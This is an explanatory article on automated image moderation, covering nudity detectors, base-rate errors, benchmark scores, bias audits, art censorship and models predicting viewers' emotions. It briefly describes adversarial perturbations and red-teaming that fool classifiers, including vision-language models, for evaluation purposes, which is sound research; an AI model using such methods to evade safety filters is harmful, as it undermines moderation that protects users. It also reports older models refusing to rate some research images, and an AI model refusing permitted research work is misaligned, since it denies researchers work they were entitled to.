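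Models of this type can take a caption along with the picture, and the policy can describe the audience. They can also use information about who posted the picture and why, if someone supplies it in writing, but they can't check whether it is true. They usually still lack much of the context. In their tests on Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues gave the models each post's text and pictures but not the conversation it belonged to.

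A written policy also has to divide sexual pictures into categories, and there is no standard way to do it.

| System | Labels for sexual pictures | Where non-sexual nudity goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | NSFW, suggestive, and narrower classes such as sexual activity and swimwear | NSFW, but "realistic NSFW" leaves out classical art and textbook diagrams |
| Bluesky | Porn, sexual, sexual-figurative (drawings and cartoons), nudity | Its own label, "nudity" |
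| LlavaGuard | Sexual content, nudity | Its own category, which a policy can permit |
| UnsafeBench | Sexual | "Sexual" |

Flagging a nude painting could count as correct in UnsafeBench but as a false positive on a site that uses Hive's "realistic NSFW" class.

### When two flags in three are wrong

Wrong flags can outnumber correct ones even when unwanted pictures are much more common than one in 10,000. Suppose a site receives a million images, 1% of which break its rules, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The detector will flag 9,500 images correctly and 19,800 wrongly.

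| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 32% of the flags are correct. To raise that to 90% without catching fewer violations, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless image in 940.

The flags are still useful if people check them. Reviewers would look at 29,300 flagged pictures instead of a million, and nearly a third of the flagged pictures would break the rules. But a site that automatically deleted every flagged picture would remove about two harmless ones for each violation.

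Testers call the share of flags that are right precision, and the share of violating pictures caught recall. They often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the example, precision is 0.32 and recall is 0.95, so F1 is 0.48. The same detector would score 0.96 on a test set in which half the pictures break the rules. A published F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test pictures broke the rules.

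Wrong flags also tend to come in clusters. Forsyth noted that if a web page showed puddings, his program would flag each picture and then the whole page. He also doubted that a monitoring system would keep anyone's attention if it reported 1,500 pictures of apple pies as pornographic every week.

### UnsafeBench: eight classifiers, 11 kinds of picture

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench because nobody had thoroughly compared the popular detectors on both photographs and AI-generated pictures. They used 158 keywords, such as "gun violence", to search LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a collection of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 results as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third settled disagreements. Removing the unusable pictures left 10,146.

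About 40% of these are unsafe, far more than on any ordinary website, so precision would be much lower in actual use. The labels are also uncertain. The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level researchers conventionally call moderate.

The 11 categories come from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator. The researchers tested five conventional classifiers, but only on the categories each one covers, and three vision-language models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. They asked each vision-language model about every picture in three different wordings and took the majority answer. They counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe". These are the F1 scores of the five classifiers that cover several categories well enough to compare:

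| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Illegal activity | 0.57 | – | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Political | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Deception | 0.65 | – | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | – | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
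| Self-harm | 0.48 | – | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Health | 0.50 | – | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The other three mainly detect sexual pictures. In that category, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.79, NSFW_Detector 0.74 and NudeNet 0.62. NSFW_Detector also scored 0.45 on harassment.

Sexual and shocking pictures are the easiest to classify, probably because the evidence is usually visible. A hateful picture may depend on a small symbol whose meaning the viewer has to know. GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful pictures but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones in that category, whereas Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Their F1 scores, 0.42 and 0.53, do not show this difference in the kinds of error they make.

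GPT-4V's overall score also depended on the wording of the question. It scored 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they included definitions. Classifying 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20, so researchers with large collections often used Q16 and NudeNet together instead. That combination scored 0.67 on the categories the two cover.

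### Photographs, generated pictures and altered pictures

Four of the eight classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures than on photographs. On sexual pictures, the score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.83 to 0.73, NSFW_Detector's from 0.78 to 0.68, and NudeNet's from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4V's overall score barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.707. Three others improved. LLaVA's overall score rose from 0.43 to 0.63 and InstructBLIP's from 0.52 to 0.59, while MultiHeaded's score on sexual pictures rose from 0.69 to 0.82.

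Training data explains part of this pattern. MultiHeaded learned only from generated pictures, while NSFW_Detector and NudeNet learned from real-world ones. Many of the generated pictures they missed looked like paintings. Qu and colleagues counted nudity as unsafe in any style, but they acknowledge that it is an open question whether artistic nudity is still unsafe. Some of the drop may therefore come from a disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

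To test robustness, the researchers took pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly and added either random noise or a perturbation calculated with the gradient sign method, PGD, or DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves a picture across the boundary between two labels. No pixel value changed by more than 1% of its range. They left out GPT-4V because they had no access to its gradients.

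Random noise had almost no effect on the conventional classifiers. Under PGD, each of the five classified at most 0.3% of the pictures correctly, while LLaVA and InstructBLIP still classified between 47% and 71% correctly, depending on the model and the type of picture. The conventional classifiers' averages over all four changes are much higher, at 29–51%, but only because random noise is one of the four.

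The vision-language models may be less robust than these results suggest, because the attack may have missed perturbations that would fool them. Finding a perturbation that makes a model write a particular text is harder than finding one that pushes a conventional classifier's score across a boundary.

Qu and colleagues also trained LLaVA on 80% of their pictures. The resulting model, PerspectiveVision, scored 0.84 on the remaining 20% and averaged 0.84 on five other collections, about the same as GPT-4V's 0.83.

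### What the 2026 tests add

Newer scores on UnsafeBench are hard to compare. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.84 for GuardReasoner-VL, a vision-language model trained for moderation. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.48 and 0.39 for the model's two sizes on a test of the same name. A gap that large more likely comes from differences in the instructions, pictures or scoring than from the model.

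Majumdar and colleagues made the most realistic recent comparison, labelling 4,000 Bluesky posts under the platform's own policy. These included a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe.

| System, on the random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
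| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Shieldstral's results show the base-rate problem in practice. It caught nearly every unsafe post, but it flagged a third of the sample, and 93% of those flags were wrong. Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts but caught few of the unsafe ones.

Only about 27 posts in the sample (2.7%) were unsafe, so a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points. The audit by Singh and colleagues, also based on 1,000 random posts, found a recall of 0.22 for Bluesky's system rather than 0.12. Some unsafe posts were rude or threatening text, which an image detector cannot catch. The difference between Gemini 3.5 and Bluesky's system is probably real, but the one between Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 may not be.

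Detailed rules helped the vision-language models more than general principles did, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. Because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, Majumdar and colleagues wrote many of these instructions from Hive's class definitions. The models did best when the written policy listed visible features, as older detectors' definitions do. The cost has also fallen since GPT-4V. Checking all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $26–49, or roughly $7–12 per thousand.

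Song and colleagues used 265 images and 28 policies to test whether models follow the policy or merely recognise risky pictures. A medical policy, for example, might permit the same exposed body that a family policy forbids. Their main measure uses pairs of cases in which the picture is the same but the correct answer differs, and a model must get both answers right. Random guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs, and giving the same answer every time would succeed on none.

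ShieldGemma 2 got 4.5% of these pairs right, and Llama Guard 4, a similar model from Meta, got 1.6%. Both evidently gave the same answer under either policy most of the time. GPT-5.4 got 45.5% right and Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6%. Song and colleagues trained their own model on matched pairs of permitting and forbidding policies, and it reached 72.1%. It classified 86% of cases correctly under the kinds of policy used in its training, close to the 88% that people achieved. Under unfamiliar kinds, its accuracy fell to 70%, while people scored 90%.

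## Where depicted content is a poor stand-in for what viewers object to

A filter meant to spare viewers disgust or embarrassment uses depicted nudity as a proxy for what would cause those feelings. The detector recognises nudity by visible skin and body shapes, and it recognises those by statistical patterns in the pixel values. Researchers and artists have found errors at each of these steps.

### Prints that only a filter would call nude

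The artist Tom White makes prints with pixel patterns that trigger nudity detectors, but without any skin or body. Bailey (2018), in *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship*, reports that Amazon's image service scored White's *Mustard Dream* at 92.4% for "explicit nudity", although people see only abstract shapes. Tumblr flagged it as adult content. White also ran detectors on the 20,000 prints in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, and *Mustard Dream* ranked above all of them, with Mel Ramos's *Tobacco Rose* second.

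White's software composes each print within a simple drawing system, guided by a trained network's responses. For this series, the network had learned from adult pictures. The prints are adversarial examples in the broad sense, except that White wanted filters to flag them. They also transfer between detectors, and his *Pitch Dream* scored high with those from Google, Amazon and Yahoo. Retraining may not have removed the weakness. Google's SafeSearch still rated another print likely "adult" and very likely "racy" five years after White made it, according to *Crimson Dream*, a page about that print from the digital art collection Le Random.

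*The politics of visual indeterminacy in abstract AI art* (2023) describes White's images as nearly perfectly legible to image recognition systems. The print probably shares some colours and curves with adult photographs, and little else is probably needed for a high score from the detectors. "Legible" suggests instead that the print contains a nude that people fail to notice. White searched for high scores, so his prints don't show how often filters flag ordinary abstract art. The museum comparison suggests that scores this high are rare.

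### Fifty pictures that look obscene for a second

Some photographs mislead people too, at least briefly. In *Does AI have a dirty mind, too?*, Migdał describes a test of 50 innocent optical illusions that look sexual at first glance. One is a photograph of a hallway in which a lamp resembles a naked bottom. The testers ran all 50 through eight detectors, including those of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, producing 400 scores.

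The detectors disagreed about the hallway, and most of them flagged a well-known birthday photograph. To compare detectors with different scales, the testers ranked the 50 pictures by each detector's score and took each picture's median rank. Pictures ranked lower when the suspicious part was small or abstract. The write-up gives no overall error rate, and one would mean little because somebody picked the pictures for being misleading.

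People who look again realize they are seeing an armpit or a hand, but a detector scores the image only once. As with the red paint, whether the flag is a mistake depends on what the filter is for. A colleague who glances at the hallway for a second may see what the detector flagged, in which case "not safe for work" is a fair description.

### Bare feet, bikinis and portraits

A detector can recognise skin correctly and still be wrong about nudity. Early programs, for example, mistook people in swimwear for naked people. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) add in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* that these programs were especially likely to misclassify people with larger bodies, who show more skin in the same swimsuit.

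Some recent measurements have a similar problem. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper about steering image generators, counts a picture as inappropriate if the detector Q16 flags it or if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts. The nine include feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of a barefoot person in a summer dress could count as inappropriate.

Such a list can have a large effect. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), NudeNet found 809 exposed body parts in 4,703 pictures that an early version of Stable Diffusion made from a standard set of risky prompts, and 424 of those parts were armpits, bellies or feet. The researchers also noticed that NudeNet often labelled men's chests as women's breasts, which matters a great deal under a rule that forbids only women's breasts.

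*Bias at the End of the Score* measures skin more carefully:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

Each term in the formula is the area of the picture that the named item covers. The numerator leaves out the face because portraits would otherwise count as heavily exposed. In a hypothetical portrait where the face takes up 60% of the person's visible area, hair 20%, clothes 10% and the neck 10%, the formula gives 0.10, while counting the face as exposed skin would give 0.70. But someone in a swimsuit still gets a high value.

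A classifier can give the right pictures a high score for the wrong reason. Birhane and Prabhu's *Large image datasets* (2020) files photographs from ImageNet's "bikini" class under "beach voyeur". The training pictures in that class had an average NSFW score of 0.86. A voyeur's photograph is presumably objectionable because the woman never agreed to it, but a catalogue photograph of the same swimsuit would show about as much skin.

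### Who gets flagged by mistake

The audit by Leu and colleagues shows which people such errors harm. They tested three detectors on harmless photographs of people, 11,106 from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and 11,628 from MSCOCO, and on a control set of 11,685 pictures without people. The detectors were NSFW-CNN, a convolutional network; CLIP-classifier, which scores CLIP's image embeddings; and CLIP-distance, the filter that came with Stable Diffusion.

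The table gives the share of GCC photographs that each detector wrongly flagged. Annotators had judged gender, skin tone and age from the pictures.

| People in the photograph | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.25% | 18.53% | 5.55% |
| Men | 0.21% | 0.66% | 4.11% |
| Lighter skin | 0.73% | 8.35% | 5.19% |
| Darker skin | 0.10% | 1.91% | 1.62% |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.07% | 1.21% | 9.13% |
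| Aged 15–29 | 0.91% | 12.31% | 6.79% |
| Aged 30–64 | 0.37% | 3.52% | 3.99% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.83% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. It flagged only one picture in the control set, so it rarely mistakes objects or landscapes for nudity. But it appears to associate people, especially women, with NSFW content. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. It flagged few men, and many of them had traits that people associate with femininity.

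Part of the gap may come from the photographs. GCC's developers collected it from the web with fewer checks, and the auditors suspect it contains more pictures resembling NSFW ones. If women wear less than men in its pictures, a detector that only measured skin would flag women more often. On MSCOCO, CLIP-classifier flagged 5.12% of women and 0.80% of men, a smaller but still large gap. CLIP-distance's gap almost disappeared there, at 1.25% against 1.24%.

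The results for skin tone and age are less certain. GCC had only 1,048 pictures of people with darker skin, so NSFW-CNN's rate of 0.10% is a single photograph. Its rate for children is based on eight photographs out of 745. Many of the flagged photographs of children showed babies undressed or in nappies, which suggests that bare skin contributed. However, the auditors could not explain the higher rates for children.

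The auditors made heat maps to see which parts of a picture a score depended on. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which calculates each region's influence from the network's internal values. For the two CLIP detectors they used RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. NSFW-CNN's maps often centred on hands or on the mouths of people eating, while CLIP-distance reacted to the food.

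CLIP-classifier's heat maps centred on faces in almost every picture. In one, a man beside the woman showed much more skin, but the map still centred on her face. A heat map can't show why a region matters, but one plausible reason is that women's faces were far more common in the training pictures labelled NSFW than in the others, so a face helped the network predict the label.

Using CLIP-classifier to clean this part of GCC would remove about 748 pictures of women and 47 of men, raising the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women from 1.75 to 2.14.

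### Nudity that classifiers miss

A nude figure's surroundings can also lower a classifier's score. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to generate 36,000 NSFW pictures with varied harmless context. The classifiers they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The classifiers could catch one kind of nudity in one setting and miss it in another, so their scores evidently reflected the whole scene as well as the body.

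These rates come from generated pictures in a collection built to expose failures, so ordinary uploads may be easier to classify. But they show that vision-language models can miss plain nudity too.

### Nudes that platforms removed

Platforms remove art both when a detector misclassifies it and when a rule treats every nude alike. Facebook has blocked paintings by Rubens, Courbet's *Origin of the World* and ancient Roman statues, according to *Art Censorship on Social Media*, a project page from the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante. In *Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024), 14 artists described how such censorship had affected their work, finances and emotional lives.

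To measure the problem, Riccio, Curto and colleagues ran three freely available detectors on 143 contemporary artworks from Don't Delete Art, a campaign group. All of the works depict nudity, and social media platforms had censored every one. The researchers also tested the detectors on nudes from the online collection WikiArt and pornography from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that each detector flagged.

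| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 censored artworks | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed, made the fewest mistakes on art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It is just less likely than the other detectors to flag nudity. No detector flagged even half of the works that platforms had censored. The platforms may use stricter detectors or have stricter rules, but outsiders cannot check because the companies keep their systems secret.

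The researchers counted every artwork as safe, which they admit is a simplification, so a "false positive" here is any artwork that a detector flagged, not necessarily a mistake. All three detectors flagged 11 of Zinaida Serebriakova's 53 paintings but only three of Amedeo Modigliani's 54, which suggests that artistic style affects the score.

Riccio and colleagues then retrained the detectors on WikiArt nudes labelled "safe" and Reddit pornography labelled "unsafe". The detectors correctly classified more than 95% of new images from both sources, but each classified only about 60% of the censored artworks as safe. Private Detector's share fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. Two thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the detectors had probably learned to separate paintings from photographs, which works for WikiArt and Reddit but not for contemporary art.

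Riccio and colleagues got better results by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with those of ten phrases, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn". This method classified 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes as safe, and caught 82.8% of the pornography. They conclude that visual information alone is not enough and that text helps. But the ten phrases were the same for every picture, and CLIP received no caption or information about who had made the picture, so its advantage must come from what it had learned earlier from captioned images. The pornography it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, so it may have treated a polished style as a sign of art.

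### Whales, Garfield and "female-presenting nipples"

Tumblr had allowed sexual pictures for years if people tagged them. In November 2018 Apple suspended its app from the App Store for hosting child sexual abuse material. Tumblr announced a ban on sexually explicit content on 3 December (Sybert, 2021) and used an automated classifier to enforce it. The rules took effect on 17 December and prohibited "female-presenting nipples", among other things.

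Pilipets and Paasonen (2020) studied 7,306 posts about Tumblr's NSFW ban in *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*. The classifier had flagged whales, dolphins, the cartoon cat Garfield and selfies of fully clothed people. It also flagged Tumblr's own announcement of "a better, more positive Tumblr", and a screenshot of that mistake received 176,664 likes, comments and reposts.

Pilipets and Paasonen also argue that on Tumblr the label "NSFW" was less a warning than a sign of value for communities of artists, queer people and others who explored sexuality there. Tumblr's default settings already hid posts tagged as NSFW, so people who didn't want to see such pictures could avoid them. A more accurate classifier would have removed more of these communities' pictures. Pilipets and Paasonen say Tumblr's owner, Verizon, was mainly protecting advertising revenue, since big brands don't want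 their advertisements next to sexual images. If so, Verizon was responding to advertisers' objections more than to viewers'.

That account of the motive is plausible, but the App Store suspension gave Tumblr another pressing reason to act. We also can't tell from the posts how often the classifier was wrong, because Pilipets and Paasonen searched for terms such as "censorship" and "flagged" and so mostly found people with a complaint. They interpret a sharp fall in the number of posts in January 2019 as disenchantment, but it could also mean that critics had left or that Tumblr had corrected some mistakes.

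Tumblr later changed its rules to allow nudity and "sexual themes" but not "sexually explicit acts", according to the wording quoted by Dazed. The newer rule is still about what an image depicts, but nudity alone no longer violates it.

### A perfect nudity detector that gets worse

Even a perfect nudity detector would make mistakes if it were used to find pictures that viewers object to. Suppose a website has 1,000 pictures, of which 80 are nude and objectionable, 40 are nude but objectionable to nobody, 30 are objectionable without any nudity, and 850 are neither. The detector flags 120 pictures, of which 80 are objectionable, so its precision is 80/120, or 67%. There are 110 objectionable pictures in all, so its recall is 80/110, or 73%.

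A realistic detector might miss 12 of the nude pictures, eight of them objectionable, and flag 17 of the 850 harmless ones. Its precision would be 58% and its recall 65%. Detecting nudity perfectly would raise precision by nine percentage points and recall by seven. Most of the shortfall comes from using nudity as a stand-in for what viewers object to.

Suppose the people who post objectionable pictures learn the rule and change half of the 80 so that no nudity shows but the effect on viewers stays the same.

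| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nude and objectionable | 80 | 40 |
| Nude only | 40 | 40 |
| Objectionable only | 30 | 70 |
| Neither | 850 | 850 |
| Accuracy at finding nudity | 100% | 100% |
| Precision for objectionable pictures | 67% | 50% |
| Recall for objectionable pictures | 73% | 36% |

The website's operators would notice the decline only if they asked viewers what they objected to or looked for complaints about pictures the filter had passed.

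Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. Nudity, for example, worked fairly well as a proxy for what viewers object to until the filter gave posters a reason to get the effect they wanted without nudity.

Tumblr's "porn bots", automated accounts that advertise pornographic websites, are a real example. Pilipets and Paasonen quote users who complained that the bots had switched to suggestive pictures of fully clothed people, which the new rules allowed, and kept advertising. Meanwhile, artists who posted nudes lost their work. Pilipets and Paasonen did not count the bots, so it is unknown how far the filter's real precision or recall fell.

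### Why websites still write rules about content

Rules about depicted content are useful because people can check a picture against them before posting. Hive's documentation, for example, specifies what its "sexual activity" class includes, down to kissing while at least one person is nude. Such rules also capture much of what people mean by pornography, as the 26 visible features in Kohut's study did.

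A rule about content also lets people appeal by pointing to the picture. A moderator can see whether it shows what the rule forbids, whereas nobody can prove that a picture would not have disturbed some viewer. This works only if the company says which rule it applied. *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026) describes the case of Emma Shapiro, an artist who campaigns with Don't Delete Art. Meta suspended her account after she posted a video of a metal pole covered in stickers made from photographs of nipples. It cited "account integrity", a category that her lawyers associate with spam and impersonation. She appealed through a one-click form with no room for an explanation, and Meta permanently deleted the account the next day, 8 December 2025.

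Shapiro's lawyers have complained to a Spanish regulator that Meta broke the European Union's Digital Services Act by failing to explain its decision clearly or offer an effective appeal. Meta never named nudity as the reason, so the case does not show that a nudity detector was at fault, but it does suggest that a checkable rule is of little use when the company cites a different one.

A rule about effects would need to specify whose reactions count, and that choice could do harm, whereas a rule about content applies the same way whoever is looking. If enough hostile viewers said that a photograph of two men kissing disgusted them, a filter based on their responses would remove it. A rule against depicted sexual acts would leave up both that photograph and one of a man and a woman kissing.

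A website can treat all viewers alike and still treat the people in the pictures unequally. Tumblr's rule about "female-presenting nipples" depended on the apparent sex of the person shown, though Migdał points out that the visible pattern is the same for men and women. Leu and colleagues found in an audit that a detector can flag women more often even when the photographs contain nothing the policy forbids. A website can reduce these problems by using gender-neutral rules and comparing error rates across groups, while keeping its rules about content.

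A predictable rule about what pictures may show protects honest artists, but it also lets porn bot operators work out what to avoid. A company could respond by banning suggestive pictures as well, but that would catch many more harmless ones. On Tumblr, a rule against mass-posting links to pornographic sites would have targeted the bots' behavior, whatever their pictures showed.

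## Predicting what a viewer will feel

A website that wants to spare its users disgust or embarrassment could try to predict those feelings directly instead of using nudity as a proxy. The model would still be an image classifier, or a similar model that outputs a rating rather than a label. But annotators would report how each picture made them feel, not what it shows, and the model would learn to predict their reports.

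### Pictures that come with ratings

Psychologists who study emotion need pictures that reliably frighten, please or bore people, so they have assembled standard sets and asked volunteers to rate them. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) used pictures from three of these sets. They took 692 from the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), which shows everyday and emotionally stirring scenes, each rated by 60 people. They also took 504 from the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS), each rated by about 40 people, and 480 from the Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI), each rated by 50 to 70.

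Raters usually answer on two general scales, valence and emotional arousal, and on several scales for specific emotions such as fear, disgust and sadness. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. On the IAPS scale, it runs from 1 (completely unhappy) to 9 (completely happy). Emotional arousal, which is distinct from sexual arousal, is how activated the viewer feels, from completely relaxed to completely stimulated. A snarling dog and a ski jump might both score high on arousal but differ in valence.

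The average of a picture's ratings becomes its label. One way to build a model is to take a network that already recognises objects, record the numbers f₁ to fₙ that it computes for each picture, and find the weights that best turn those numbers into the average rating:

predicted rating = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₙfₙ + c

Suppose three of these numbers measured how strongly the network detects blood, a baby and a beach, each from 0 to 1. Real ones rarely have such clear meanings. With weights of −3, 1.5 and 2 and a constant of 5, a baby on a beach gets a predicted valence of 8.5, and a pool of blood gets 2. If the raters had found beaches dull, the beach weight would be smaller, but the network would be the same.

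### Provocative poses, two puppies and 61,046 videos

In *Detecting Sexually Provocative Images*, Ganguly, Mofrad and Kovashka (2017) made an early attempt to look beyond bare skin. They had in mind a parent who wants to restrict what a child sees, and they argued that a pose or facial expression can make a picture provocative. Their system estimates the percentage of bare skin, the posture, the gestures and the facial expression, then combines these estimates in a second stage. They report that it detected sexual innuendo more accurately than existing methods, which looked only at skin. Their label, "provocative", falls somewhere between describing what a picture shows and describing what it makes viewers feel, much like Google Cloud's "racy".

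EmoNet predicts which feelings a picture will evoke. Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, built it from AlexNet, a network that recognises objects, and tested it on more than 25,000 images and films. CU Boulder's *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019) reports that EmoNet sorts pictures into 20 categories, 11 of them reliably. It identified pictures that evoke craving or sexual desire with more than 95% accuracy, but had trouble with confusion, awe and surprise. This is roughly what one would expect of a network adapted from object recognition, since pictures that evoke sexual desire mostly show bodies, while surprising pictures can show almost anything.

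Some of EmoNet's other labels were odd. It labeled a black screen "anxiety" and a puppy "amusement", but two puppies "romance". It seems to have learned that pictures of couples are romantic and applied this to dogs. The researchers suggested that such networks could help people screen out negative images, which would mean filtering images by the feelings they induce.

For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues collected far more data. They removed the sound from 61,046 short videos. An average of 13 people per video chose from 27 emotions and rated how strongly they felt each one. The researchers kept the full distribution of answers, because a video that frightens most viewers won't frighten all of them. The best model's first choice was among the viewers' top three emotions for 68.9% of test videos. Always answering "amusement" would have scored 35.7%.

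For a second collection, nine people compared two videos and said which was more pleasant. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed. Here the model gives each video a score s, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer video B to video A:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(s_B − s_A))

Scores of 1.2 and −0.3, for example, give a probability of 82%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the video people preferred. The best version, which had already been trained to recognise what people in videos are doing, ranked 86.7% of the test pairs correctly. The same design without that earlier training ranked 63.4% correctly, so most of the best version's advantage over guessing came from the earlier training.

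Mazeika and colleagues removed inappropriate videos with a nudity detector and then by hand, which makes their data less useful for a filter. They also discourage using the data in deployed products because their annotators may not represent other cultures or any particular individual.

### Sixteen models and three picture sets

Nowicki and colleagues asked 16 existing vision-language models what an average person would feel, and compared the answers with the raters' averages. They did not fit a model to ratings.

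In the first task, each model named the main emotion each picture would evoke. The best F1 scores, weighted by how common each emotion was, were 0.69 on IAPS, 0.84 on NAPS and 0.75 on LAI-GAI. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the first two sets but only 0.61 on the third, where it recognised 17% of the pictures that people had rated highest for joy. Every model did poorly on anger and surprise, and average F1 for each was about 0.12 on IAPS. However, anger was the top emotion for only 22 of the 692 pictures, so a few mistakes could change its score considerably.

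In the second task, seven of the models rated every picture 50 times on each scale, with some randomness, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows how these averages correlated with people's ratings of the IAPS pictures. It also gives the estimated correlation between the ratings of two halves of the human raters, which is roughly the best anyone could expect of a model.

| IAPS scale | Seven models, average correlation | Gemini 3 Flash | Two halves of the raters | Seven models, average error (points out of 9) |
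|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| Happiness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Fear | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Disgust | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Sadness | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Anger | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Emotional arousal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Surprise | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.48 |

The models were good at telling pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones, and nearly as good at predicting disgust and fear, which matter more for filtering. They were much worse at predicting emotional arousal. Disagreement among the raters explains some of this, but not most, since agreement between the two halves of the raters was still 0.85. On LAI-GAI, agreement was only 0.69, and the models averaged 0.44. Nowicki and colleagues suspect that emotional arousal is too broad a concept, because it combines bodily activation, alertness and a sense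 of energy, and that it depends more on context than disgust does.

These results may already be somewhat out of date. The tests ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newer models, reached 0.74 for emotional arousal on NAPS, compared with an average of 0.52.

The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react, which a correlation does not measure. Suppose a model rates every picture exactly 1.5 points more disgusting than people do. The correlation is 1, yet a filter set to hide everything the model rates above 6 would hide every picture that people rated above 4.5. An operator could subtract the excess if it were constant. Changing the instructions is less dependable. Telling models to use the top of the scale sparingly cut Gemma 3's average error on IAPS from 1.41 points to 1.17, but raised that of a smaller model, Qwen 2.5, from 1.34 to 1.40.

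*AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a test of 23 models. About 72% of the mistakes in naming emotions concerned intensity, such as confusing amusement with contentment, and only 28% confused pleasant with unpleasant. The benchmark separately tests recognition of the emotion that people in a picture show and the one that viewers would feel. When the researchers covered the faces in 500 pictures whose emotion was still clear from the rest of the scene, F1 fell by 11.1%. A model that relies this heavily on faces might do badly on a picture of someone smiling while doing something disgusting.

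Nowicki and colleagues also tried describing the rater to two of the models, using LAI-GAI. Giving only the rater's age, gender and country generally made the predictions worse. Adding the rater's mood before seeing the picture improved some predictions, including those of emotional arousal, but the effects were small and sometimes went in opposite directions for the two models. They call this an exploratory pilot, and it is weak evidence for or against describing the rater.

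Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to process 88 of the pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused 34. GPT-4.1's refusals all involved nudity or explicit sex, while Gemini's also covered corpses, accident victims and predators eating their prey. The newer models from both companies didn't refuse any pictures. The older two models' scores are therefore based on a slightly different and probably milder set of pictures.

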